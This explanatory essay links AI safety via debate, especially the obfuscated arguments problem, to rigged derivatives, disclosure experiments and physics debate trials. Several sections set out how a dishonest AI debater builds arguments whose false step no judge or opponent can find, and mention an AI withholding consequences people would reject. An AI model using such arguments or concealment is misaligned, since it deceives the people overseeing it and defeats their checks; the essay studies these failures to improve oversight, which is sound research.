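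Readers raised two other objections under CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from a technology-policy center at Princeton. The first was that a problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that actually occur. Barak replied that the paper's assumption is about typical cases of exactly the kind in the model, though he granted that he and his coauthors had not thoroughly studied derivatives in actual use. The second was that a buyer may need only an approximate price. An approximation would help if it could distinguish a security worth $4,800 from one worth $740, but if the conjecture holds, no feasible calculation can do that reliably.

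### When the discount exceeds the value of the bad loans

Without securities, a buyer loses at most what the bad loans fail to pay. In Arora and colleagues' model, all-or-nothing securities let bad loans cause larger losses if buyers can't check for rigging.

The table gives the lemons discount under two assumptions about the buyer. N is the number of loan classes, M the number of securities, D the number of loans in each security, and n the expected number of bad classes. The formulas show how the discount grows in large markets and leave out constant factors. The figures in brackets use an N ten times M and a D of 10,000.

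| What the bank sells | Buyer with unlimited computing power | Buyer with a real computer |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| All-or-nothing securities | n × N/(M√D) (0.1n) | n × √(N/M) (3.2n) |
| Ordinary senior tranches | n × N/(MD) (0.001n) | n × √(N/(MD)) (0.03n) |

In the middle row, securities shrink the discount for a buyer who can rule out rigging and enlarge it for one who can't. The discount grows because the payout is all or nothing, so one default too many costs the buyer everything. With an ordinary senior tranche, each default beyond the threshold costs her one more dollar, so the discount can't exceed what the bad loans were worth. If the rigged security in the example were an ordinary senior tranche, its holder would lose about $54 on average instead of about $4,050. The bank would still profit from rigging, but much less.

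Ordinary tranches were far more common than all-or-nothing securities. Arora and colleagues reply that even an ordinary tranche behaves somewhat like an all-or-nothing security, because a small first loss can lead to a lower credit rating, a collapse in price and lawsuits. They also consider securities built from other securities. In the all-or-nothing version, the discount is close to zero for a buyer with unlimited computing power, but for a real buyer the rigged product almost never pays.

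Honest sellers also lose money because of this. In one example, Arora and colleagues suppose that a seller needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents. The table shows how much the seller loses because buyers lack its information, as a percentage of what the loans would be worth if none were bad.

| How the seller sells | Loss |
|---|---|
| Loans sold without pooling | 6.2% |
| One pooled security | 1% |
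| Many all-or-nothing securities, buyers can check | 2.3% |
| Many all-or-nothing securities, buyers cannot check | 8.5% |
| No sale at all | 9% |

Buyers who can't check the pools assume the worst, because a seller with many bad loans would always rig them if nobody could notice. The two results for many all-or-nothing securities depend on illustrative values for buyers' beliefs, but they show how a seller can be worse off with the securities than without them.

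### A contract built on two primes

A simpler example from the same papers shows how a seller can know something that no buyer can work out, even from information in plain view. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard when they are large. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977. Finding the two primes from that product takes more effort, and for a product of 1,000 digits no known method would finish in a plausible amount of time.

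Arora and colleagues imagine a contract that contains such a number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percentage, is the last digit of one of its factors. Suppose forecasters expect 3 percent and the number ends in 7. If its two primes end in 3 and 9, the contract will probably pay. If they end in 1 and 7, it probably won't. The seller chose the primes and knows which case applies, but the buyer can't tell even after reading the whole contract, and so doesn't know how much to pay for it.

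Nobody trades contracts like this. Arora and colleagues use the example to show that a seller can easily create an information advantage, then argue that rigged mortgage pools have the same effect in a more natural product. In both cases, the seller has the advantage because it built the product. Barnes and Christiano also use factoring to illustrate the problem in debate, but in their example neither debater made the number by multiplying its primes.

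A seller can also gain an advantage through computing power alone. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014) finds that accurately pricing options to buy other options can take so many steps that the party with more computing power may have an advantage. This resembles the gap between a strong debater and a weak judge. But neither debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so neither has such an advantage over the other.

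### Proving innocence

A bank that has rigged its securities could prove it by pointing to the cluster, but an honest bank would have to prove that no cluster exists, and nobody knows a short, general way to do that. Mathematicians widely believe that for many problems of this type no short proof is possible. The honest bank therefore can't prove that its securities are sound, as the seller of a good product does when markets unravel. Buyers can't treat its silence as bad news about its loans, because honest and dishonest banks would be equally silent.

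One solution is to choose the pools for the bank. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that sellers use a published diagram designed so that every small group of loans is spread over many securities. The bank can still decide which loan goes in which position, but no arrangement lets it concentrate the bad ones in a few securities. A buyer only has to check that the bank used the diagram, which is easy.

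If each loan appears in d securities, and every small group of loans reaches at least d − Δ different securities per loan, then the bank can shift at most 2Δ/d of the value it might otherwise have shifted by moving bad loans around. With d = 20 and Δ = 1, that is a tenth. Zuckerman's result allows defaults to depend on shared causes such as the state of the economy, so it covers more realistic loans than Arora and colleagues' main example. This protection does not reduce the ordinary lemons discount, because bad loans remain bad whichever securities hold them.

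Choosing the pools by an apparently random rule would be weaker. If the rule took its randomness from the current time, for example, the bank could try many moments until it found a favorable assignment.

Arora and colleagues suggested changing the payout rule instead. In one design from their 2009 version, the payout depends on whether the number of defaults is odd or even, which a seller can't predict by fixing a few loans. This makes an awkward product, because an extra default might help the buyer, and whoever controls the last loan to be settled controls the payout. A second design takes the majority result in each group of three loans, then the majority in each group of three results, and so on until one answer remains. With 6,561 loans, a seller would need to fix around 81 to swing an ordinary count, but about 256 to swing this one. Buyers can find a cluster that dense after they learn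 which loans defaulted. Arora and colleagues showed only that these designs work in their simplified model, and did not know whether anyone would want to buy them.

Both remedies make the outcome less sensitive to a few bad parts, and the newer debate protocols also require this kind of stability.

### Warranties and the moment of truth

A six-month warranty works on a used car because the buyer learns by driving it whether it is a lemon, and doesn't have to say which part was faulty. The buyer of a mortgage security also learns whether it fails, but honest securities sometimes fail through bad luck. A bank that refunded every failure would be taking back the risk it wanted to sell. So buyers need a penalty for the rigging rather than the failure, such as a clause that fines the bank if anyone finds a cluster that random assignment would not have produced.

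Whether such a clause would work depends on how much buyers can learn from the defaults. If every loan in a bad class fails and half the loans in a good class do, buyers can see afterwards which classes were bad and look for them among the failed securities. Arora and colleagues then make the classes harder to tell apart by giving good classes default rates anywhere from 20 to 80 percent and bad ones from 50 to 80 percent. Bad loans still default more often, at 65 percent on average against 50, but half of the good classes now have default rates in the same range as the bad ones, so buyers who lose money can't show that the bank caused the loss.

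The 2011 article states this result more firmly than the longer 2012 paper supports. The 2012 paper proves it for a somewhat different model and assumes that another search problem is hard. In that model, a buyer can tell from simple counts that somebody has planted a cluster but can't find it. She is in much the same position as the opponent in an obfuscated debate, who knows that the argument is wrong but can't say where. The clause can also hurt an honest bank, which may create a cluster by accident when it builds pools under many other constraints. A buyer who happens to find that cluster could collect the fine.

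In one way, a warranty would suit debate better than it suits mortgage securities. Bad luck can't make a true claim false, so if the answer later became known, the designers could penalize the debater who had defended the wrong side without anyone having to find the false step. For instance, a reviewer who defended a faulty program might lose points when the program crashed.

The truth about an AI system's answer often never comes out, or comes out too late. Barnes and Christiano are concerned with a system that recommends a plan, foresees consequences that people would reject, and doesn't mention them. Waiting to see what happens would mean suffering those consequences. Where there is no ground truth to check against, they expect most incentive schemes to reward the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors over the one the system believes is best. Debate has to rely on the judge's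 verdict instead, and an obfuscated argument makes that verdict unreliable.

### A price and a verdict

The 2011 article claims that any feasible way of pricing must either overvalue rigged securities or undervalue honest ones. In the example, an honest security is worth about $4,790 and a rigged one about $740. A buyer who can't tell them apart has to offer the same price for both. Whatever price she picks, her overpayment for the rigged one and her underpayment for the honest one add up to about $4,050.

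A judge faces a similar problem if she can't tell long, sound arguments from obfuscated ones. If she accepts 70 percent of these arguments, she accepts 70 percent of the false claims and rejects 30 percent of the true ones. Whatever share she accepts, her two error rates add up to 100 percent, so she can reduce one only by raising the other.

The premise that the good and bad kinds can't be told apart has weaker support in debate. Arora and colleagues define precisely the two kinds of security that buyers can't distinguish, and they name the conjecture this depends on. For debate, the evidence is that Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would reveal obfuscated arguments and didn't find one. A better-informed judge might still find one, but as long as she can't, the claim about prices also applies to her verdicts.

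A buyer can act on her doubt differently, by lowering her offer or not buying. If half of the securities on sale are rigged, she can offer about $2,770 for each. That price will be wrong for every security, but over many purchases she gets what she pays for, while honest sellers lose about $2,000 on each sale or stop selling. The 2009 paper makes the same point in general terms, that if half the sellers rig their products, buyers take half the discount off the price.

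A judge who has to name a winner can't adjust her ruling gradually, as a buyer can adjust an offer. If one in ten of the arguments she can't check is obfuscated, she will be right most often by ruling for the proposer every time. At four in ten, she should still do so, but she will accept four times as many false claims. At six in ten, she should rule against all of these arguments, including the sound ones. Over the same range, the buyer's offer would have fallen steadily, from about $4,390 to $3,170 to $2,360. Some protocols let the judge give a probability instead of a winner, which restores part of this flexibility.

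Even then, errors in opposite directions don't cancel as they do for an investor with thousands of securities. Whoever relies on the verdict has to act on one particular claim, for example by deciding whether to install a program, and rejecting a safe program doesn't offset the harm of accepting a dangerous one.

The honest side also has fewer options in debate. An honest bank can keep its loans, and if it needs cash badly enough, selling them at a discount may still leave it better off. An honest debater who loses because the judge distrusts long arguments has no other judge to turn to. Only the designers can do something like declining to trade, by not using debate for claims whose only supporting arguments are too long to check and would fail with a single error. Buyers in Arora and colleagues' market face a similar choice between an all-or-nothing security and a simpler one, but the simpler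 security still gives them some return on the same loans, while designers who set a claim aside get no answer to it.

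## The factoring argument: both debaters know the claim is false and neither can find the false step

The seller of the contract built on two primes knows the primes because she multiplied them. Barnes and Christiano also use a product of two primes to explain obfuscated arguments, but their debaters argue about a number that somebody else made. Cryptographers published that number, the 617-digit RSA-2048, as a challenge, and no known method could recover its primes on any existing computer.

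The debate is about whether any smaller prime divides RSA-2048. The dishonest debater, acting as proposer, answers that none does. It picks a number X and makes two subclaims: no prime below X divides RSA-2048, and no prime above X does. Together they imply its answer, which is false, so at least one subclaim must be false.

Both debaters can easily discover that the answer is false. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The test proves this without revealing that 91 is 7 × 13. For RSA-2048 the same calculation takes about 2,000 squarings, which an ordinary computer finishes in under a second.

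The example needs a small adjustment to work exactly. RSA-2048 has one prime factor on each side of its square root. An opponent who knows this can always name a false subclaim, because there is a factor above any X smaller than the square root and below any X larger than it. The proposer can avoid this by considering only factors up to the square root, because every composite number has a prime factor in that range. It then claims only that there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root, and exactly one of these subclaims is false.

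The proposer also has to choose X so that the debaters think each subclaim is equally likely to be false. If it chose 100, the opponent could check that none of the 25 primes below 100 divides the number, then attack the subclaim about the upper range.

An opponent who could always pick the false subclaim could factor the number. The product in the last section, 39,888,977, has a square root of about 6,315 and a smaller factor of 5,683. The first correct choice would narrow the search to the numbers from 3,158 to 6,315, the second to 4,737 through 6,315, and the third to 5,526 through 6,315. Each choice halves the range, so at most 13 choices leave a single number. For RSA-2048, about 1,024 correct choices would be enough. A debater who can't factor the number therefore can't reliably make those choices.

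The opponent can therefore say only that one of the subclaims is wrong, not which one. The proposer can make the same complaint about the opponent's argument, which consists of a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable.

If the debate follows the opponent's argument down to a statement the judge can check, she will always find it correct. If it follows the proposer's argument, she will find an error only when it happens to reach the factor itself, and a random path would do so less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. In older debate protocols, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw. On Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, Barnes said that draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is useless.

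### Why a judge could spot this example

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would cause trouble in a real debate. The opponent could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The judge would then hold the proposer's failure to name a mistake against it, but not the opponent's failure to name the false subclaim. A reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument, and in this case she probably could. Designers could also ban this recognizable type of argument.

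The judge can solve this case because she can learn how hard each search is, but she may not be able to learn that about an argument on an unfamiliar subject. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed a wrong proof for years, so a proof may be unsound even when experts have looked for a mistake and found none.

Their post also has a version in formal logic that doesn't need factoring. The proposer of a false claim F picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then makes two subclaims: that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the second subclaim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. A debater who can't determine whether A is true therefore can't tell which subclaim to attack.

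The proposer can repeat the trick to defend each subclaim. To support A, it picks another uncertain statement B. It claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. After two rounds there are four subclaims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be it. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, still with exactly one false. Although the proposer built the argument, it knows no more than the opponent about which one is false.

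### What each side could reveal

The contract seller could end the buyer's uncertainty by naming one of her primes, and the buyer could check it with a single division. A court could order her to do this, or the buyer could pay her to. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 argument doesn't know a prime factor to reveal.

A debater can also plant a flaw, for example by multiplying two large primes it chose and defending the claim that the product is prime. The table shows how three remedies work depending on who knows where the flaw is.

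| Who knows the location | Example | Inspection by the judge | Cross-examination of the proposer | Rewards for confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The RSA-2048 argument | Finds the flaw only by luck | Reveals nothing about the location | The proposer can admit the claim is false but can't show where |
| The proposer alone | A number the proposer made from its own primes | Finds the flaw only by luck | Makes the proposer commit to details or contradict itself | The proposer can name the false step, and the judge can check it |
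| The opponent | A code reviewer who knows which library version is running | The opponent takes the judge to the flaw | Stops the proposer from changing its story | Unnecessary |

Cross-examination works best on a debater that depends on ambiguity. Barnes told Filan about a debater that used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of an argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The opponent can ask a saved copy of that debater which it meant. If the copy settles on one meaning, the opponent can attack the step where that meaning fails. If it answers at random, it contradicts itself when asked again.

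A debater that had planted primes could keep denying that it knew any. Barnes expects the opponent to see through a planned answer, because the debaters are copies of one model and share activations, the internal values the model computes as it works. If that is right, a debater's secret is less safe than a bank's, since a bank does not share its private records with its customers. Shared activations would not help find an unplanted flaw, because neither copy knows where it is.

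Barnes and Christiano also deduct a small part of a debater's score each time it chooses which step to examine next. Barnes explained that this works because the debaters know which mistake is real. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, winning is worth 1 point, and a debater loses 0.02 points for each of the ten choices needed to reach a single step. An opponent who knows where the flaw is loses 0.2 points and wins 1, while a dishonest opponent attacking a sound argument loses 0.2 and wins nothing.

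If nobody planted the flaw, an honest opponent has to guess, and it reaches the false step once in 1,024 attempts. On average, it therefore also loses about 0.2. The fee was meant to discourage attacks on sound arguments, but here it equally discourages an honest opponent who knows that the claim is false.

Rewards for confession have a similar problem. When the proposer knows which step is false, the judge can check that step before giving the reward. The reward must still be smaller than the reward for a sound argument, or proposers with true claims will plant flaws to confess them.

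When nobody knows which step is false, designers can reward only an admission that the claim is false, and the judge may be unable to check that admission. The reward must be more than a dishonest proposer expects to earn by arguing and less than an honest proposer expects to earn. If the judge accepts sound and obfuscated arguments about equally often, those two amounts are almost the same.

### Random checks and heavier penalties

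A judge could also ignore what the debaters know and check steps at random. In the earlier illustration, ten checks of a 1,000-step argument with one false step find the flaw 1 percent of the time. The numbers that follow are also hypothetical.

If the judge never makes a mistake, a heavy penalty is enough to deter false arguments. Suppose a proposer earns 1 point when its argument passes and loses points when the judge rejects a step. Even if the judge catches a false argument only once in 100 debates, a penalty of more than 99 points means the proposer loses points on average by making it. A proposer with a sound argument never loses points.

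Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true steps. A wholly true argument passes ten checks with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, so it fails about 9.6 percent of the time. The false argument fails whenever she picks the false step, and otherwise as often as a true one does:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.096 ≈ 0.105, or 10.5 percent.

Both honest and dishonest proposers now incur the penalty. Whatever its size, dishonest proposers lose only about 9 percent more to it on average than honest ones. With a penalty of 99 points, an honest proposer would lose about 9.5 points per debate to the penalty and gain an average of 0.9 points from arguments that pass.

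In principle, a penalty between about 8.6 and 9.5 points would deter the dishonest proposer and still leave the honest one with a small gain. A higher penalty would deter both. To set a penalty within that range, the designers would have to know the judge's error rate almost exactly. If she wrongly rejected 1.1 percent of true steps instead of 1 percent, sound arguments would fail 10.5 percent of the time, as often as the false argument did at the 1 percent rate.

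Checking more steps doesn't solve the problem. With 100 checks, the judge rejects the true argument 63 percent of the time and the false one 67 percent. If she checks all 1,000 steps, she rejects almost every argument, true or false.

Reading each rejected step a second time would help if her mistakes were careless. The true argument would then fail only 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for the false one, and a penalty of a few hundred points could separate them. A second reading would not help if she rejected a true step because she didn't understand it, since she would probably reject it again.

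For the RSA-2048 argument, even a perfect judge would need a penalty more than 10³⁰⁰ times as large as the prize.

Random checks work much better when an argument can fail only if many of its steps are false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and a random check finds one of those about a quarter of the time. Ten checks would expose the proposer in more than 90 percent of debates. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one of them makes the claim false, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

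### When opposed parties bring out the truth

Economists have argued that a person deciding between opposed parties can rely on them to bring out the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this is true. They assume that the parties can offer verifiable information, which the decision maker can trust once she sees it.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a single gasoline seller under a law against false advertising. If the gasoline has an octane rating of 89, the seller can truthfully advertise it as "at least 70" or "at least 85". A skeptical buyer reads every such claim in the way least favorable to the seller, so she takes "at least 85" to mean exactly 85. The seller then does best by stating 89. This is unravelling again. It doesn't require a competitor, but the buyer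 must understand what the seller wants and which facts matter.

Parties with opposed interests can make up for a buyer's lack of understanding. Suppose the seller wants the buyer's estimate of a rating to be as high as possible, and a rival wants it to be as low as possible. Both know that the rating is 89 and can prove it. If the buyer believes it is 91, the rival proves that it is 89, and if she believes it is 87, the seller does. One of them has a reason to correct her unless she believes the truth.

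Milgrom and Roberts find that when interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. Competition alone is generally not enough for an uninformed or unsophisticated decision maker. The printer companies, for example, compete for customers, but none gains by correcting a buyer who ignores the price of ink.

Debate seems to fit the favorable case, because a zero-sum score makes the debaters' interests directly opposed. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, go further than Milgrom and Roberts. They find that very little proof is enough when the decision maker knows only that the speakers disagree about what she should do, since one of them will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion.

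These results still require that somebody can prove something. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) says the usual conditions are that the parties are well informed and that misreporting is prohibitively costly.

In an obfuscated debate, the opponent knows that the claim is false and wants to correct the judge, but it can't point out the false step because it doesn't know which one it is. It could instead argue for the opposite answer. This works in the RSA-2048 example because the proof about the primality test is short, so the example is harmless. In harder cases the opponent's own argument is also long, and the proposer can claim that there is a mistake in it.

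Sometimes the opponent may have no step-by-step argument to give. Barnes told Filan that a model may know something because a rule of thumb kept working throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that it worked well on both the first and second halves of the training data, and invite a challenge to either claim. But an efficient model would not have kept a record of how the rule performed on each example. A challenger could not tell which half to attack, just as the opponent in the factoring debate could not find the false step.

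The judge can't solve this by treating every long argument as false until a debater proves that it has no flaw. The seller of 89-octane gasoline can answer a skeptical buyer with a test result, but an honest proposer with 1,000 sound steps has no comparable proof to offer.

### Searches that money can't buy

Economic models usually treat finding evidence as a matter of effort. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), for example, model a trial in which two opposed parties search for evidence that consists of many separate pieces of hard information. They ask how the threat of cross-examination affects what the parties look for and submit. When a search takes a feasible amount of effort, a party with more at stake can justify searching longer, so a higher reward can bring out evidence that a lower one would not.

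A long argument can be like this too. If a debater can recognize a false step when it reads one and needs a minute for each, it can read all 1,000 steps in under 17 hours. An honest opponent with enough at stake would do this and point out the false step, even if the judge had time to check only a few. Barnes and Christiano add that with enough computing power to check every step, an elaborate debate is unnecessary. Both debaters could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for flaws.

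An argument is obfuscated only if neither debater can find the false step, either because the argument has too many steps to read or because they can't tell whether particular steps are true. A larger reward then doesn't help. If the opponent looked for a factor of RSA-2048 by trying all of the roughly 2^1,024 candidates, doubling its computing power would only halve the time. Better factoring methods need far fewer steps, but still far too many to carry out.

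The proposer does almost no work, since it only has to choose X. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the obfuscated arguments problem as one in which the dishonest debater follows an efficient strategy that forces its honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

The search can also become intractable even when each part is easy, because arguments branch. Suppose a claim depends on 50 supporting papers out of 99, and the case for each paper depends on 50 out of 99 further subclaims. Finding a flaw takes on the order of 50 checks at one level, 2,500 at two and nearly 100 quadrillion at ten. If every level has the two-thirds majority in the earlier example, each level multiplies the checks by 4 instead of 50, and ten levels take about a million.

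*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can obtain a verdict on any question but can't use any information about how people reach it. Raising the opponent's reward or the proposer's penalty does not reduce the number of checks.

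## Two experiments: complex reports in a laboratory and physics debates before human judges

A judge with time for only a few checks could treat an argument's complexity as a warning sign, much as a cautious shopper distrusts a contract with forty pages of conditions. This works best when only people with something to hide write complicated reports. The more often a true answer also takes a long argument to defend, the more often she will wrongly distrust honest debaters.

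### Truthful reports that are hard to read

Jin, Luca and Martin (2022), in *Complex Disclosure*, ran a laboratory experiment that differs in one respect from their earlier one on silence. Senders again have private information, such as a number only they can see, but this time they must report it truthfully and can choose only how complex to make the report.

A report can be true and still be hard to read. Someone who has to report the number 3 can write "3" or "8 − 5 + 9 − 7 − 2", which is also 3. A reader who does the sum carefully will get the right number, but a hurried reader may get it wrong.

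Jin and colleagues found that senders used complex reports more than half the time, although the complexity was unnecessary. Senders benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes when they read such reports. If the mistakes had been random, too high as often as too low, senders would have gained nothing from them on average. A sender does better when the receiver guesses high, so senders with low numbers have a motive to write complex reports. A sender with the highest number can only lose from a misreading.

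The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that receivers may make these mistakes because they are naive about why senders write complex reports, or because they are overconfident about their own ability to read them.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 5, all equally common, and senders with a 1, 2 or 3 write complicated reports while the others write plain ones. A receiver who can't understand a complicated report should guess 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. A naive receiver doesn't realize that senders with high numbers avoid complexity, so she guesses 3, the average of all five numbers. The sender with a 1 then gains two points and the sender with a 2 gains one.

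An overconfident receiver may understand the senders well. She does the sum, gets 5, and guesses 5. If she knew how often she makes mistakes, she would suspect her arithmetic, because senders with a 5 write plain reports, and she would guess lower. She needs to find out how often she is wrong, and warning her that senders hide low numbers wouldn't help much, because she thinks she has worked out this number correctly.

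If receivers had neither fault, complex reporting would unravel, as silence does in theory. In the example, the sender with a 3 would switch to a plain report first, and the sender with a 2 would follow. Distrust works here because every sender can write the plain number at no cost, so a receiver can fairly hold a complex report against its sender.

### Companies with good news write complicated reports too

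Aghamolla and Smith (2023), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, found that company managers with very bad news and those with very good news both issue more complex reports than managers whose news is in between. The laboratory experiment might lead one to expect the most complex reports from the worst companies.

The charts in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* sort companies into ten groups by how their share price moved when they announced their results, and compare the groups on several measures of how hard the text is to read. One measure, the Fog index, uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. The pattern is clear but slight, since the averages for all ten groups lie between about 19.5 and 19.65 years. An investor who marked down every company with a difficult report would be relying on a very weak signal and would mark down some of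 the best companies.

Aghamolla and Smith explain the pattern with a model in which managers' use of complexity depends on how sophisticated investors are. Managers make only bad news complex when investors are unsophisticated, but those with very good news also write complex reports when investors are sophisticated. Complexity can therefore obscure a bad result or give capable readers more information, and a reader can't tell which from the complexity alone.

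*Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (Bertomeu, 2023), a response to their model by the accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu, proposes an alternative in which a simple report signals a good surprise, so investors are more skeptical of complex ones. His version is closer to the laboratory result. The two models disagree about whether companies with the best news would want to write simply, and an investor would need to know whether they would before relying on her distrust of complex reports.

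### Debating icebergs and trains

In Barnes and Christiano's trials, AI safety researchers and paid contractors debated physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Physics problems have definite answers, so the researchers always knew which debater was wrong, but the answers are often surprising enough that an untrained judge can't rely on intuition.

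The researchers drew the arguments as trees. The answer is at the top, the subclaims that imply it are underneath, and each subclaim may have subclaims of its own. Each entry is called a node, and the bottom nodes, where the splitting ends and the judge decides, are called leaves. In one tree, the dishonest answer is that something speeds up. Below it are two questions, and answering "yes" to both implies that the thing speeds up.

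An argument tree can fail because a leaf is false or because a node doesn't follow from the nodes below it. The second fault resembles that of the laboratory reports, since every statement can be true and the whole can still mislead. To catch it, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which side's main answer is better, given the answers both sides have just offered. An honest debater who finds each statement true can then argue that the statements don't support the conclusion.

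Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had been studying. They published argument trees meant to show this. At the early forks, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

### The recipe, with an undated letter

Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe in which the proposer keeps adding subclaims that are probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. Each subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say.

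To take an example from outside physics, suppose two debaters argue about whether an undated letter was written before 1650. It wasn't, and both know this, perhaps because an expert they trust has told them. The dishonest debater, as proposer, claims that the letter's watermark was in use by 1650. This would have to be true if the letter were that old. If the letter is later, the proposer thinks the claim has a one-half chance of being true. It makes the same kind of claim about the ink, the spelling and the clerk who signed the letter, and continues until it has made ten claims.

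If the ten tests are independent, a later letter would pass all of them only one time in 1,024. A judge who began with an open mind and accepted all ten subclaims would be reasoning correctly if she concluded that the letter is almost certainly old. But about five of the subclaims are false, and the proposer does not know which.

If an archive could settle whether the watermark was in use by 1650, the opponent would look it up. So the proposer chooses subclaims that neither side can look up and supports each one by the same method. For the watermark, it might claim that the papermaker whose initials appear in it had taken over the mill by 1650. Again, this must be true if the watermark was in use by then and may be false otherwise.

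False statements become rarer with each level because a true subclaim has only true statements beneath it, while about half the statements beneath a false one are true. About 50 percent of the subclaims are false at the first level, 25 percent at the second and 12.5 percent at the third. At the tenth, fewer than one in 1,000 are false, although the argument as a whole is just as wrong.

Barnes and Christiano also found that the tactic does not depend on their formal trees. Debaters used it when one person explained and the other asked questions, and in debates where both wrote freely. Its value is harder to judge in free debate, because a dishonest debater has many simpler tricks available there.

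### What the honest trees looked like

Suspicion of complex arguments is not a good defense, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees of honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree drawn. In a tree about the iceberg problem, the honest side had written more than 20 nodes and reached a leaf on only one branch.

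That tree had another weakness. Its writer noted that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one node, because the writer had not worked out which Wikipedia passages could support it. The honest side would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its weight and the upward push of the water and the air. A true answer can thus have a badly built argument, and when a judge sees an argument fail at a node, the cause may be a poor explanation rather than a false answer.

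The debaters also barely disagreed at the leaves. In the honest trees, the widest gap was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. Such small gaps can still decide the debate, even if an opponent says nothing unreasonable about any single leaf. If the opponent says that each leaf has a 96 percent chance of being true and that errors are independent, it is claiming that an argument with 17 leaves is as likely to be wrong as right, and that one with 30 leaves has a 29 percent chance of holding.

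At each leaf, the judge decides which debater's probability is closer to the truth. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a statement with a 98 percent chance of being true, for which the dishonest debater claims 99.99 percent. If the win simply went to whichever debater gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest one would win 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by how much the outcome favors one side's probabilities over the other's.

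Under a logarithmic version of this rule, the honest debater falls behind by 0.02 points each time the statement is true, because ln(0.9999/0.98) is about 0.02. When the statement is false, it gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points. On average, it comes out ahead by

0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09 points.

The rule rewards accuracy, but it is hard to apply for a judge who is never told the outcome and must rely on her own confidence. Suppose the honest side says 99.99 percent and the dishonest side says 96 percent. She will favor the honest side only if she is more than about 99.3 percent sure. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to decide for the honest debater, which they considered probably unreasonable. Few people can tell whether they are 98 or 99.5 percent sure of a statement about buoyancy.

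They considered two features that might still distinguish the dishonest trees, but honest trees can share both. The first is that a dishonest debater's argument is not the reason it holds its belief. An honest debater may also have to argue differently from how it thought, because it may have used an instinct or shortcut that the judge has no reason to trust, and must then either justify it or do without it. The second is that dishonest arguments are long and depend on every part being right. The honest trees are long too, and an error in any one of many nodes could undo them.

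### Why a true answer can need a long argument

A physicist may recognize the right answer to the iceberg problem in seconds. Her reason is short because it uses concepts such as buoyancy that took her years to learn, and she trusts those concepts partly because they have always worked for her. To convince someone without that training, she has to replace each concept with simpler steps and defend them.

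Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts can justifiably be 90 percent sure of an answer in many more cases than they can, in reasonable time, write out an argument that shows a layperson it is 90 percent likely. If such an argument has 30 leaves and all must hold, a judge who wants to be 90 percent sure of the conclusion must be about 99.65 percent sure of each leaf. The physicist doesn't need to be that sure of each part, because she never divided her judgment into 30 parts.

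The length of an honest argument depends on how much more the debater knows than the judge. A sender in the laboratory could always write "3", but the physicist cannot put the iceberg argument in one line that a layperson can check. The length of her argument is therefore no evidence that she is hiding something.

A dishonest opponent can also make an honest argument longer by disputing more of it, whereas the laboratory senders alone decided how complex their reports would be.

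A judge who refuses every long argument will never accept a false claim that needs one, but she will also reject every true claim that needs one, and the share of true claims that do can vary greatly. Suppose half of the claims she sees are true, and every false claim comes with a long argument. If 5 percent of the true claims need a long argument, 95 percent of the long arguments she refuses are for false claims. If 80 percent of the true claims need one, only 56 percent are.

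The physics trees suggest that difficult questions are closer to the second case, but they are weak evidence for any particular share. Barnes and Christiano published a few dishonest trees and two partial honest ones, built by people who knew which side was which. They did not have judges read sound and obfuscated trees without knowing which was which, so there is no measured rate at which judges confuse them. Better writers might have found shorter honest arguments. The researchers also selected the problems for debating, and easier questions might have produced quite different honest trees.

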